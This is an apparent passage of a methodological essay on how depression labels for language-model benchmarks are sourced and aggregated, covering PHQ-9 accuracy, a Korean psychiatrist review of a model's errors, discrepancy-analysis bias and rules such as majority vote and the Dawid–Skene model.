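The choice of answer format could greatly affect which model a benchmark favors. Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody knows how many people in that group would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, the usual method, which picks the model that most often matches the majority, would choose one whose decisions agreed with people's 55% of the time, even though another model reached 84%. The 30% is an assumption, so the example shows only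 a possible effect. Nobody appears to have run this comparison with psychiatrists grading depression.

### Where "insufficient information" begins

An "insufficient information" option would let psychiatrists record the reservations they could only put in comments in the Korean review. But they could then also disagree about how much information is enough. One psychiatrist might require a statement about mood in the past two weeks and mark narratives 5 and 12 insufficient. Another might accept childhood adversity and a suicide attempt as enough, and grade them mild and moderate. Their measured agreement would then be lower than under forced choice, although they would be recording more of what they think.

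The two Romanian psychiatrists disagreed about which notes were insufficient, which shows that experts can set this threshold differently. Model-based judges also vary. In an earlier panel, Xu and colleagues found that the odds of calling a symptom assessable were 3.3 to 3.4 times as high for two judging procedures as for two others. If the stricter procedures called a symptom assessable from a given text 30% of the time, the more lenient ones would do so about 59% of the time.

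Raters may also mark a text "insufficient" when it is answerable but difficult, especially late in a long session. If a project then drops every text that any rater marked this way, it will lose many of the people whose depression is hardest to recognize.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between judging that something is absent, explicitly stating that the text is unclear, and giving no answer. One dataset it discusses let annotators mark a text as very unclear, and they did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows (1.6%). Storing those marks or the empty fields as "normal" would wrongly treat uncertainty as evidence of health.

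Asking raters a concrete question, such as whether the text describes the speaker's mood or interest in the past two weeks, should reduce the differences between them. Raters who answer no could still give their best grade and name the missing fact, as the Romanian psychiatrists did for notes they found insufficient. For narrative 12, a rater might write "moderate, but nothing on current mood". A developer could then decide whether to use the grade.

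## What the label is a label of

The invented widow scored 7 on the PHQ-9, her interviewer rated her normal, and a psychiatrist who had only the transcript thought she was moderately depressed. A dataset could use any of these as her label. They can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because a questionnaire, an interview and a reading of a transcript measure different things. A developer who downloads a file of texts marked "depressed" or "normal" therefore needs to know how those labels were assigned.

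### Four sources of labels

| Source of the label | What it records | Common ways it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | How often people say that symptoms have bothered them lately | People forget, play symptoms down, or report tiredness that has another cause |
| Diagnostic interview | Whether an interviewer finds that the person meets the criteria | Interviewers disagree, and some must follow a fixed script |
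| Self-declared diagnosis | That the person has written about having a diagnosis | The diagnosis may be old or untrue, and people who never mention one count as healthy |
| Reader's judgment | What the text suggests to someone who has nothing else | The text may omit symptoms or describe a time long past |

Questionnaires are cheap and put the same items to everyone. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* that the weaknesses of questionnaires include respondents' faulty memory, wish to make a good impression, and lack of trust. They also report that researchers widely regard clinical diagnosis as the gold standard.

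Even that standard is unreliable for depression, with a kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials. A conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* describes fully scripted interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid. Two interviewers reading the same script may get the same answers, even if a clinician who could probe further would have reached a different diagnosis. Every kind of interview also depends on what the patient is willing and able to say.

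A self-declared diagnosis is the weakest of the four. Researchers usually find one by automatically searching posts for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with depression" (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2024, *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*). These phrases don't indicate severity and often don't include a date.

### How closely the PHQ-9 follows an interview

The best evidence on the PHQ-9 comes from Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. They pooled individual records from 100 studies, in which 44,503 people filled in the questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks. Sensitivity is the share of people with major depression who screen positive on the questionnaire, and specificity is the share of people without it who screen negative.

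At a cutoff of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 85% against semi-structured interviews. Sensitivity was only 64% against fully scripted interviews and 74% against the MINI, a brief scripted interview. The 88% that the sleep-center study quoted for semi-structured interviews comes from an earlier analysis of 17,357 people by Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019).

At the cutoff of 5 used for the Korean review, sensitivity measured against semi-structured interviews rose to 98% and specificity fell to 53%. The table below applies these rates to 1,000 people, 140 of whom have major depression, about the share in the studies that used semi-structured interviews.

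| | Cutoff of 5 | Cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled depressed, with major depression | 137 | 119 |
| Labeled depressed, without it | 404 | 129 |
| Labeled normal, with major depression | 3 | 21 |
| Labeled normal, without it | 456 | 731 |

Only about a quarter of the people labeled "depressed" at the lower cutoff have major depression, compared with about half at the higher cutoff. The "normal" label is correct much more often, particularly at a cutoff of 5, where it is wrong for about 3 people in 459.

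Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, found the same tendency to overcount. In 44 studies, 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression according to a semi-structured interview. This is partly because the score doesn't account for impairment or medical causes. The cutoff is also deliberately low so that screening programs miss fewer ill people, even if that means interviewing some healthy ones.

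Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 14 matched the interviews best on average, but in any new study it could put the share of depressed people about 14 percentage points too high or too low. Choosing a cutoff to suit one's own data is risky too. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the cutoff that looked best ranged from 3 to 18 across individual studies, and half the studies had 28 cases of major depression or fewer.

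### What existing datasets record

Puspo and colleagues reviewed 45 collections of text from outside social media, 33 of which cover depression or related conditions. Some take their labels from diagnoses in medical records and others from the Hamilton scale, the PHQ-9 or similar instruments. Four use what people disclosed about themselves on forums, and one collection of Thai forum posts uses a keyword search. Most of the papers don't explain the choice of instrument.

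The review's table shows how unclear the origin of a label can be. It leaves the instrument blank for more than a dozen collections. For several others, it gives an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa in place of the instrument, which doesn't show what the annotators were judging.

Puspo and colleagues conclude that the different methods can complement one another and "collectively serve as gold standards". I agree that the methods can be complementary, but they can't all be gold standards if they give the same person different labels, as they do for the widow.

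Researchers often call DAIC-WOZ a clinical interview dataset, which describes its text, but its depression label is the participant's score on the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire. Moon and colleagues report an AUC of 0.880 at a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10. That figure measures how well the model predicts participants' self-reports, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement with a clinician's diagnosis.

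*DepreSym* (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences rather than people. Three assessors judged whether each of 21,580 sentences from Reddit gave information about the writer's own state on one of 21 depressive symptoms. For loss of energy, "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting for me right now" counts, but a general remark about electrolytes and low energy doesn't.

One assessor had a background in psychology and the other two in computer science. On the first three symptoms, their median kappa was 0.38. They then met to discuss ambiguities and judged the same sentences again, this time without an "undecided" option, and the median rose to 0.55. Over all 21 symptoms it was 0.58. The discussion probably helped, but removing "undecided" and seeing the sentences a second time could also have raised agreement.

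Pérez and colleagues published two sets of labels. The stricter set counts a sentence as relevant only if all three assessors accepted it, which gives 2,471 relevant sentences. The looser set requires at least two assessors and has 4,531. The same GPT-4 judgments had a kappa of 0.38 with the stricter labels and 0.57 with the looser ones.

**PRIMATE** contains 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum where people seek help with depression. Five crowd workers marked whether each post answered each item of the PHQ-9. Their reported kappa was 0.67 at first and 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved, which looks like excellent agreement.

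Milintsevich and colleagues rechecked one symptom, loss of interest or pleasure, in 170 of the posts. One of them, a practising clinical psychology intern, marked whether each post mentioned the symptom and whether it contained clear evidence of it. The kappa between the original labels and the intern's judgments was 0.09 for a mention and 0.03 for clear evidence. Of the posts labelled in PRIMATE as showing loss of interest, only 27% mentioned it and 9% gave clear evidence. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing somebody else's symptom.

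These figures can't be generalized to the whole collection because one person did the rereading, loss of interest is hard to define, and Milintsevich and colleagues chose posts on which a language model had made at least one error. Still, a clinically trained reader of some of the same posts saw little of what the crowd workers had marked, even though the workers agreed well with each other. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right.

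### The same predictions against different labels

The table compares the model's answers on the sixteen Korean narratives with each available label, showing how much the results depend on the choice of standard. The counts are new calculations from the published grades.

| Standard | Model's answers that match |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 5 | 0 of 16 |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 10 | 4 of 16 |
| Psychiatrist A, depressed or normal | 14 of 16 |
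| Psychiatrist B, depressed or normal | 14 of 16 |
| Both psychiatrists, where they agreed | 12 of 12 |

The zero is by design, because the review covered only the model's errors. Four of the errors (narratives 1, 2, 6 and 14) would disappear with a cutoff of 10, because the model's predicted score and the participant's score would both be in the normal range. Six of the sixteen participants scored 4 or 5, so a one-point difference on the questionnaire could have changed their labels.

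The model matches the psychiatrists less closely on severity. If PHQ-9 scores of 15 or more count as severe, the model's grade matches psychiatrist A's on seven of the sixteen narratives and psychiatrist B's on seven. For narrative 12, it predicted a score of 24, well above that cutoff, but both psychiatrists graded the narrative moderate.

### Was the questionnaire wrong?

Moon and colleagues suggest that the model's confident answers may, in some cases, "better reflect clinical reality" than the participants' own PHQ-9 scores. Their evidence is that two psychiatrists both agreed with the model on twelve of the sixteen narratives and never both agreed with the PHQ-9. This supports their suggestion only if the psychiatrists judged independently of the model and their reading of the transcript is a better guide to the person's health than the PHQ-9.

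The two psychiatrists' independence is doubtful. The paper lists both among the three people who designed and conducted the study and helped write the first draft. It describes their task as checking whether the model's predictions fitted their own clinical judgment, and most of their comments open with a verdict on the model, such as "Model's judgment is appropriate." A confident explanation may sway someone who reads it before grading.

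The psychiatrists clearly didn't just copy the model, since their severity grades often differed from its scores. But each psychiatrist gave the same yes-or-no judgment of depression as the model on fourteen narratives, and the same judgment as the other psychiatrist on only twelve. This doesn't prove that the model influenced them, because with only two possible answers, the model had to match one of them whenever they disagreed.

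The psychiatrists, like the model, had only the transcript, so an undated account of an old illness could mislead all three in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence that the model reads such stories much as these psychiatrists do, but much weaker evidence about how the speakers had been for the past two weeks.

### Explaining a low score

Both psychiatrists graded as depressed ten participants who had scored between 1 and 4 on the PHQ-9. In their comments, the psychiatrists offer a reason for the low score in four cases (narratives 3, 4, 7 and 8), call the reason unclear in narrative 6, and give none for the other five.

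Narrative 8 is the best evidence against the questionnaire. The speaker had lost their parents and siblings, cried a lot when alone, and said "I even feel like I want to die." Most of the phrases the model picked out are in the present tense, and one describes thoughts that "repeat again and again". Yet the PHQ-9 score was 2. The psychiatrists read the speaker's question, "Isn't everyone like this?", as a sign of resignation. That is plausible, because a person who thinks everybody feels this way may not report it as a problem. Whatever the correct label is, a clinician would want to talk to this speaker, but screening by questionnaire alone would not have flagged them.

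Narrative 3 is more puzzling. The speaker scored 4 on the form but talked about sadness, constant worry and a past suicide attempt, and the psychiatrists suspected misreporting. Moon and colleagues say that scores can be inaccurate because people have limited emotional awareness or want to make a good impression. Neither reason fits this speaker well, since they could name their feelings and had just described them to an interviewer on a recording. The speaker might have misunderstood the form, or the sadness might concern their life as a whole more than the past fortnight.

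In narrative 6, a woman described her husband's betrayal and irresponsibility with money, months of hating him, extreme stress and insomnia. She also spoke happily about her home and her daughter's achievements. Both psychiatrists graded her mild, the model predicted 8, and she had scored 4. A score of 4 could come from insomnia nearly every day, which gives three points, and one other symptom on several days, which gives one. The published phrases mention insomnia, sadness and anger at her husband, well short of the five symptoms the manuals require for a depressive episode. She could be sleeping badly because of a miserable marriage without being in a depressive episode, in which case both her story and her score would be accurate.

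### How often does a low score hide depression?

One defense of the model is that self-report misses people who don't recognize their own depression. A man who has been low for twenty years may regard it as his character and tick "not at all", while a listener hears hopelessness in everything he says. This is a serious point, and narrative 8 may be an example, but its weight depends on how common such people are.

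In the pooled studies, about 3 people in 459 who scored below 5 had major depression. Moon and colleagues held back 740 participants from training as the Korean test set, which should contain about 460 people with scores that low if it resembles the full dataset. At the pooled rate, about three of them would have major depression, or between one and seven given the margin of error in the sensitivity estimate. The psychiatrists found ten among the model's errors alone, about seven more than the pooled rate predicts for the whole low-scoring group.

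This comparison is rough, partly because Negeri and colleagues left out people recruited from psychiatric settings, while the Korean participants included psychiatric patients, so more of them may have been depressed. People with poor insight may also deny low mood to a clinician as well as on a form, and the pooled studies would then have counted them as correctly labeled. But a clinician can notice a flat voice and ask about it. *Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care* (Inoue, Tanaka and colleagues, 2012) compared the PHQ-9 with a trained psychiatrist's diagnosis in a Japanese psychiatric clinic. The PHQ-9 detected most current depressive episodes, and patients who screened negative rarely had one.

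So the questionnaire probably missed one or two of the ten, and the psychiatrists probably read too much into several of the others. Nobody can tell which are which without going back to the participants.

Scoring a language model against the PHQ-9 can never show that the model is better than the PHQ-9, because every difference counts as the model's error. *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states* (Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about language measures in general and tests a way around it. In the study, 297 people wrote about a time when they had felt depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, without using that word. Another 434 people read the stories, summed up each writer's state in five words, and filled in four questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, from the writer's point of view. The study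 compared both the words and the questionnaires with the emotion the writer had been asked to write about, which didn't depend on either method.

A program using the five words identified the right emotion for 64% of the stories, compared with 44% for one using the questionnaire scores and about 25% for guessing. This supports the idea that a few words can carry information that scales lose. It doesn't show that language detects depression better, because the task was to recognize the theme of a story about a past period, and the PHQ-9 wasn't designed to distinguish satisfaction from harmony. The design is still useful, because finding out whether a model or a questionnaire is closer to the truth requires a third measurement independent of both.

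### Why rechecking only the errors flatters a model

Medical laboratories have long faced a version of this problem when a new test for an infection disagrees with the established test on some samples. One response is to run a third test on those samples and let it decide. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, calls this discrepancy analysis and reports that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, gives the practice special attention in its guidance on inappropriate ways to report accuracy.

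Rechecking only the labels a model disagrees with raises its measured accuracy, even if the rechecking is random. If a model matches the labels on 540 of 740 texts, its accuracy is 73%. If someone then settles each of the 200 mismatches by tossing a coin, about 100 tosses will favor the model, those labels will change, and accuracy will rise to 86%. If the coin had decided all 740 labels, accuracy would have been about 50%. The whole gain arises because changing a mismatched label can only raise accuracy, and the 540 matches, where a change could only lower it, were never rechecked.

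The psychiatrists sided with the model far more often than chance would predict. If they had chosen between the model and the PHQ-9 at random, the probability of siding with the model on fourteen or more of the sixteen narratives would have been about 0.2%. But they read none of the narratives on which the model and the PHQ-9 agreed, and they might have overturned some of those labels too.

Moon and colleagues did not change any labels or recalculate their accuracy, so they avoided the worst form of the error. Doing so would have raised accuracy only slightly anyway. The model classified 72.8% of the 740 test cases correctly, or roughly 539 people. Changing all twelve labels where the psychiatrists agreed with the model would raise that by 1.6 percentage points, to 74.5%. If a full review had also overturned twelve of the 539 labels that the model matched, just over 2% of them, accuracy would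 not have changed. The 72.8% comes from the standard version of the model, while the sixteen errors come from a version that also wrote explanations. Moon and colleagues don't report how many confident predictions that version made, so its error rate among them is unknown.

Laboratory researchers can handle such results carefully. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. The two disagreed on 86 results, and a third test matched the new one in 55 of them and the established one in 31. Although the split favored their test, the researchers wrote that the third test did not establish which result was correct, because they had used it only on the disagreements. They did not reclassify any results.

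A related shortcut is to build the labels from a model's own output. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the passages in PRIMATE posts that showed each PHQ-9 symptom. Three clinicians then reviewed its output, and the study kept what they agreed with as "ground truth". The clinicians' kappa was 0.74. However well the clinicians agree, this method removes posts that GPT-4o got wrong, so a similar model will tend to score well on the rest.

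The recheck of PRIMATE was fairer because the new labels could either raise or lower the model's measured accuracy. Milintsevich and colleagues picked posts on which their model had got at least one of nine symptoms wrong, but the intern reread all of them for loss of interest, including those where the model had matched the original label for that symptom. Accuracy fell from 58% against the original labels to 56% against the new labels for a mention of the symptom and 51% against those for clear evidence.

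A fair check of the Korean narratives would be to mix the sixteen errors with a random sample of the other test cases and have psychiatrists from elsewhere grade them all blind. This would take a few more days of reading. Clinical interviews with the same participants would be better still, but they would have to take place within days of the recording, and it is too late for that with people who told their stories in 2021. The hospitals' records may hold diagnoses from around that time for the participants who were psychiatric patients.

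### Matching the label to the claim

| Claim about a model | Label it needs | What the Korean study provides |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts how people will answer the PHQ-9 | PHQ-9 scores | Scores for 740 test participants and an AUC of 0.789 at a cutoff of 5 |
| It detects depressive disorder | A semi-structured interview at about the same time, by a clinician who has not seen the model's answer | No such interviews |
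| It reads a narrative as a psychiatrist would | Grades from several psychiatrists who read a random sample of the texts without the model's answers | Two psychiatrists' grades for sixteen of the model's errors |

The study supports the claim about the PHQ-9 well. Predicting questionnaire scores is useful, for instance with recordings from people who never filled one in. A developer who makes this claim has no reason to relabel narrative 8, because the speaker did score 2 and the model predicted 10.

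Most readers will assume that a "depression detection" model detects a disorder. PHQ-9 labels are a rough substitute for a diagnosis, and how rough depends heavily on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 5, most of the people labeled "depressed" would probably not be diagnosed with major depression. The psychiatrists' readings can't replace a diagnosis either, because the psychiatrists never met the participants.

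The psychiatrists' grades are the right kind of label for testing whether a model can read a text as a psychiatrist would. A model that can could help sort large numbers of texts for human attention. The sixteen cases are encouraging on the simple question of who sounds depressed, but they don't show how often the model and a psychiatrist would agree on ordinary narratives.

The wording of a result can make clear what standard it was measured against. When the comparison test is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Similarly, reporting "73% agreement with a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5" instead of "73% accuracy" makes a result much harder to misunderstand.

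Researchers can also collect more than one label from the start. Puspo and colleagues list a Korean collection of 166 clinical interviews that has both PHQ-9 and Hamilton scores. A developer can score a model against each label and see whether its errors are concentrated among patients whose own ratings disagreed with the clinician's.

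## Turning several opinions into one label

A benchmark based on psychiatrists' judgments needs several psychiatrists to grade each text, but its final file usually holds one label per text, so someone has to choose a rule for turning the grades into a label. In the Korean review, psychiatrist A graded narrative 15 normal and psychiatrist B graded it severe. Suppose a third psychiatrist, C, grades it mild.

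| Rule | Label for narrative 15 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on the four grades | None, because no grade has two votes |
| Majority vote on depressed or normal | Depressed, by two votes to one |
| Average, rounded to the nearest grade | Mild |
| Average, rounded up | Moderate |
| Adjudication | Whatever a further expert decides |
| Unanimous cases only | None, because the narrative leaves the dataset |
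| Dawid–Skene model | Depends on how the three graded other narratives |
| Label distribution | One third each for normal, mild and severe |

Each rule makes an assumption about why the psychiatrists disagree, and works badly when the real reason is a different one.

### Votes and averages

A majority vote works well when the raters are answering the same question, are right more often than wrong, and make unrelated mistakes. If three psychiatrists each sort 80% of texts correctly into depressed and normal, and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one psychiatrist alone.

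A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two raters. The Korean review would have no majority grade for eleven of its sixteen narratives, and for four it would have no majority on whether the person is depressed. A third rater guarantees a majority when there are two options, but not when there are four grades. In the Johns Hopkins study, which used a seven-point scale, the three psychiatrists each gave a different score to nine of the 77 notes.

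Merging the grades before voting gives narrative 15 a majority for "depressed". But that majority combines a vote for mild depression with a vote for severe, from psychiatrists who may disagree greatly about how ill the speaker is.

Averaging uses the order of the grades, but it assumes equal steps between them. If normal is 0 and severe is 3, the average for narrative 15 is 1.33, which is closest to mild. Rounding up gives moderate, which none of the three psychiatrists chose.

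If one of two raters is consistently stricter, averaging their grades also averages their thresholds. The average of A's and B's grades falls halfway between two grades for eleven of the sixteen narratives, so the rounding rule determines those labels. A developer who picks a rounding rule without much thought is in effect choosing one psychiatrist's grades, since rounding up reproduces B's grade for fifteen narratives and rounding down reproduces A's for fifteen.

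A bigger panel makes the average less dependent on any one person, but only if everyone reads every text. In large projects, different raters usually read different texts, so two equally ill people can receive different labels because a stricter psychiatrist read one person's text. Subtracting each rater's usual difference from their colleagues from that rater's scores before averaging would help, if the raters share enough texts to estimate the difference.

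The middle grade, or median, avoids some of these problems. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale, and could also choose the boundary between two neighboring levels. The label was normally the median rating. Physicians could vote to remove a case instead of rating it, which sometimes left four ratings. If the middle two differed, the label was the boundary between them if there was one, and otherwise the higher rating.

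As a result, each of the 667 labels was either a rating that some physician chose or a boundary between two levels that physicians had endorsed. Severity labels could work the same way, with "mild to moderate" as a permitted answer. The median still reflects the panel's habits, so if three of five psychiatrists rate strictly, the labels will be strict too.

### Adjudication and dropping disputed cases

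Adjudication assumes that another expert or a discussion can find the right answer. This is reasonable when someone overlooked a sentence or misapplied a rule, because the adjudicator can point to the mistake. For narrative 15, the outcome would probably depend on which period the adjudicator grades. If the text is indeterminate, the adjudicator's decision is one more guess, but it appears in the dataset as the answer.

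*Ask Before You Diagnose* had a senior psychiatrist settle disagreements instead of using the original hospital diagnoses. The hospital's clinicians had met the patients and may have known things missing from the notes, so a model could read the notes correctly and still not reach their diagnosis. For the same reason, if a label is meant to test reading, the adjudicator should see only what the model will see.

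Adjudicators normally see only the cases on which the first raters disagreed, so if both raters mistook an old episode for a current one, nobody reviews the label. Rechecking only a model's errors has the same weakness. Here too, it would help to mix in some cases on which the raters agreed, without telling the adjudicators which ones they are.

Some projects drop every case without unanimous agreement, assuming that disputed texts are faulty or unimportant. In the Korean review, this would leave narratives 1, 2, 5, 6 and 12. None of them is severe, because A never used that grade, so the set couldn't test how a model handles severe depression. Three of the five (2, 5 and 12) are also the ones that both psychiatrists thought contained too little information. The filter would remove narrative 8, whose speaker talked about wanting to die, but keep a cheerful story that hardly mentions distress.

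### The Dawid–Skene model

A vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one is careless or unusually strict. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's errors without knowing any correct answers. The model assumes that every case has one true grade, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table containing the probability of each answer for each true grade. For a strict psychiatrist, the table might show a 50% chance of answering "severe" when the true grade is moderate.

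Anyone who knew the true grades could fill in the error tables by counting, and anyone who knew the error tables could work out the likely true grades. Dawid and Skene's method starts with neither and alternates between them:

1. Guess the true grade of each case, for instance from the share of raters who chose each grade.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each answer to cases of each grade. This produces the error tables and an estimate of how common each grade is.
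3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each grade for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For each grade, step 3 multiplies how common the grade is by the probability of each rater's answer if that grade were true. It then divides each product by the total for all four grades to get the probability of that grade. The table shows this for narrative 15, using invented figures in which A tends to grade low and B tends to grade high.

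| True grade | How common | A answers normal | C answers mild | B answers severe | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 8% |
| Mild | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0105 | 76% |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 14% |
| Severe | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 2% |

Mild is by far the most likely label because A often calls mild cases normal, C usually recognizes them, and B sometimes exaggerates them. B's "severe" would count for more if B rarely used it wrongly. If B called only 0.1% of normal cases, 0.5% of mild cases and 5% of moderate cases severe, the probability of mild would fall to 52% and that of severe would rise to 22%. The same three grades can lead to different conclusions depending on the raters' track records, which a vote doesn't take into account.

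In Dawid and Skene's original data, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and gave the patient's fitness before surgery a grade from 1 to 4. One of them graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven grades. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a modern version of the model to these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

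The model put about 38% of patients in grade 1, 41% in grade 2, 14% in grade 3 and 8% in grade 4. All five anaesthetists appeared fairly accurate, and their mistakes were usually off by one grade. The model estimated that the anaesthetist who graded every patient three times gave grade 1 to 86% of the patients whose true grade was 1, and grade 2 to another 10%.

For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gave one grade a probability of nearly 100%. Of the other five, one still had a 98% probability of being grade 3. Patient 3's grade was the least certain, with a 40% probability of grade 1 and a 60% probability of grade 2. A dataset that stored only the most likely grade would list patient 3 as a 2, the same as a patient whose grade was almost certainly 2.

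Nobody had a separate measure of the patients' true fitness, so the near-certainty shows only that the grades fit together well under the model's assumptions. One assumption is that the ratings are independent of each other once the true grade is fixed. The anaesthetist who graded every form three times probably had the same opinions each time, and may have remembered some of the forms. Counting those grades as three separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it should.

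The fitting method can also cause overconfidence. Dawid and Skene's original method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as if a rater could never make a particular mistake. Pullin and colleagues consider this implausible and recommend averaging over many possible error tables. The original method also finds only a local maximum (*Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection*, 2022), so a different starting guess can lead to a different answer.

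The model also needs far more data than the Korean review provides. With four grades, each rater's error table contains 12 separate numbers, and the grade frequencies add three more. For two raters, the model must estimate 27 numbers, but a four-by-four table of their grades supplies only 15. Countless pairs of error tables would fit A's and B's grades equally well, including some in which A is nearly always right and others in which B is, so the analyst's assumptions would determine the answer.

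Adding more raters would not correct errors that all the raters share. If every psychiatrist reads twenty narratives by people who have recovered from moderate depression and treats the old symptoms as current, every psychiatrist will grade all twenty moderate. The model receives the same grades as it would for twenty people who are moderately depressed now, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It labels all twenty moderate with high confidence and estimates that the psychiatrists are accurate.

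If two psychiatrists both mistake normal narratives for moderate depression and a third correctly answers "normal", the model is likely to treat the third as prone to missing moderate depression and give that psychiatrist's opinion less weight on other narratives too. Only information from outside the ratings, such as a clinical interview, could reveal the error.

### How the rule changes a model's score

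Li and colleagues compared language models' scores with the average score of their three psychiatrists, with the majority score, and with the score on notes where all three agreed. The table gives the weighted kappas. The second version of GPT-4o had six example notes in its prompt.

| Standard | Notes | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
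| Majority score | 68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Unanimous score | 22 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's ratings of the notes stayed the same, but its kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 depending on the standard. Adding examples seemed to make it slightly worse by two of the standards and slightly better by the third. These differences are tiny, but the choice of standard would change which version ranked higher on a leaderboard.

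The set of notes changed along with the rule, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from each. The 95% intervals for GPT-4o also overlap, at 0.78 to 0.90 for the average, 0.70 to 0.85 for the majority and 0.77 to 0.94 for the unanimous notes. The unanimous figure is the most flattering but the least informative, because it leaves out 55 of the 77 notes, the ones on which a psychiatrist might most want a second opinion.

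The majority figure is the lowest, which is odd because that comparison excludes the nine notes on which all three psychiatrists differed. Rounding may partly explain this. Li and colleagues say they rounded averages "up as needed". If they always rounded up, a note scored 3, 3 and 4 would get an average label of 4 but a majority label of 3. GPT-4o scored 22 notes above the average label and only nine below it, so rounding up would tend to bring the labels closer to its scores.

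The average also makes a model look better relative to the psychiatrists. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.85 against the average but at most 0.83 against any individual psychiatrist, and the kappas between psychiatrists were 0.77 to 0.78. Averaging removes some individual quirks that neither a model nor a colleague could predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the result. A fairer test would compare both the model and each psychiatrist with the average of the other two psychiatrists.

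The choice of labels matters for training as well as scoring. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues studied eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 patient cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and doses of adrenaline. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.383.

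The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another intensive care unit. The models' predictions diverged, with pairwise kappa averaging 0.255 and ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. One consultant had put 3% of the Glasgow cases in the middle grade, and another 37%. Each of their models reproduced its consultant's grading well, but the two models agreed little with each other (kappa 0.27). Similarly, a model trained on psychiatrist A's sixteen grades would have no examples labelled "severe", while one trained on B's would have four.

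Sylolypavan and colleagues then tested the models against patients' actual outcomes, using 2,600 records, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants had an F1 score, which here measures overall accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.254. Another was trained on a vote among only the most "learnable" consultants, meaning those whose grades a model could learn to reproduce well. It scored 0.438 and beat nearly all the models trained on a single consultant's grades.

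The researchers therefore recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them. This could help identify careless raters, but learnable labels are not necessarily correct. For example, a consultant who gave every patient the same grade would be the easiest to imitate. The test was also harsh, because a model had to answer A for patients about to leave and E for those about to die, although the consultants had graded how ill patients were, not what would happen in the next hour. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and less extreme cutoffs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the ordinary one.

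They also looked for a "super expert" whose judgment could settle disagreements and found no sign of one. The consultants' grades were anonymous, so nobody could check whether the senior ones did better. The researchers instead measured the correlation between how well each model reproduced its consultant's grades and how well it did on the new patients. It was 0.51, which is little evidence of whether a senior psychiatrist would make a good adjudicator.

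### Keeping the disagreement in the label

A label distribution records the share of raters who chose each grade. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that reducing these shares to a single label favors models that match the label over models that express realistic uncertainty. Suppose six of ten psychiatrists call a text depressed and four call it normal. One model gives a 99% probability of depression and another gives 60%. A common penalty squares the difference between the model's probability and the label, with depressed as 1 and normal as 0.

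| Standard | Penalty for the 99% model | Penalty for the 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, "depressed" | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Average over all ten psychiatrists | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Scoring against the majority label rewards the first model for a nearly certain prediction about a text that divided the experts. The second model does better when predictions are scored against all ten opinions.

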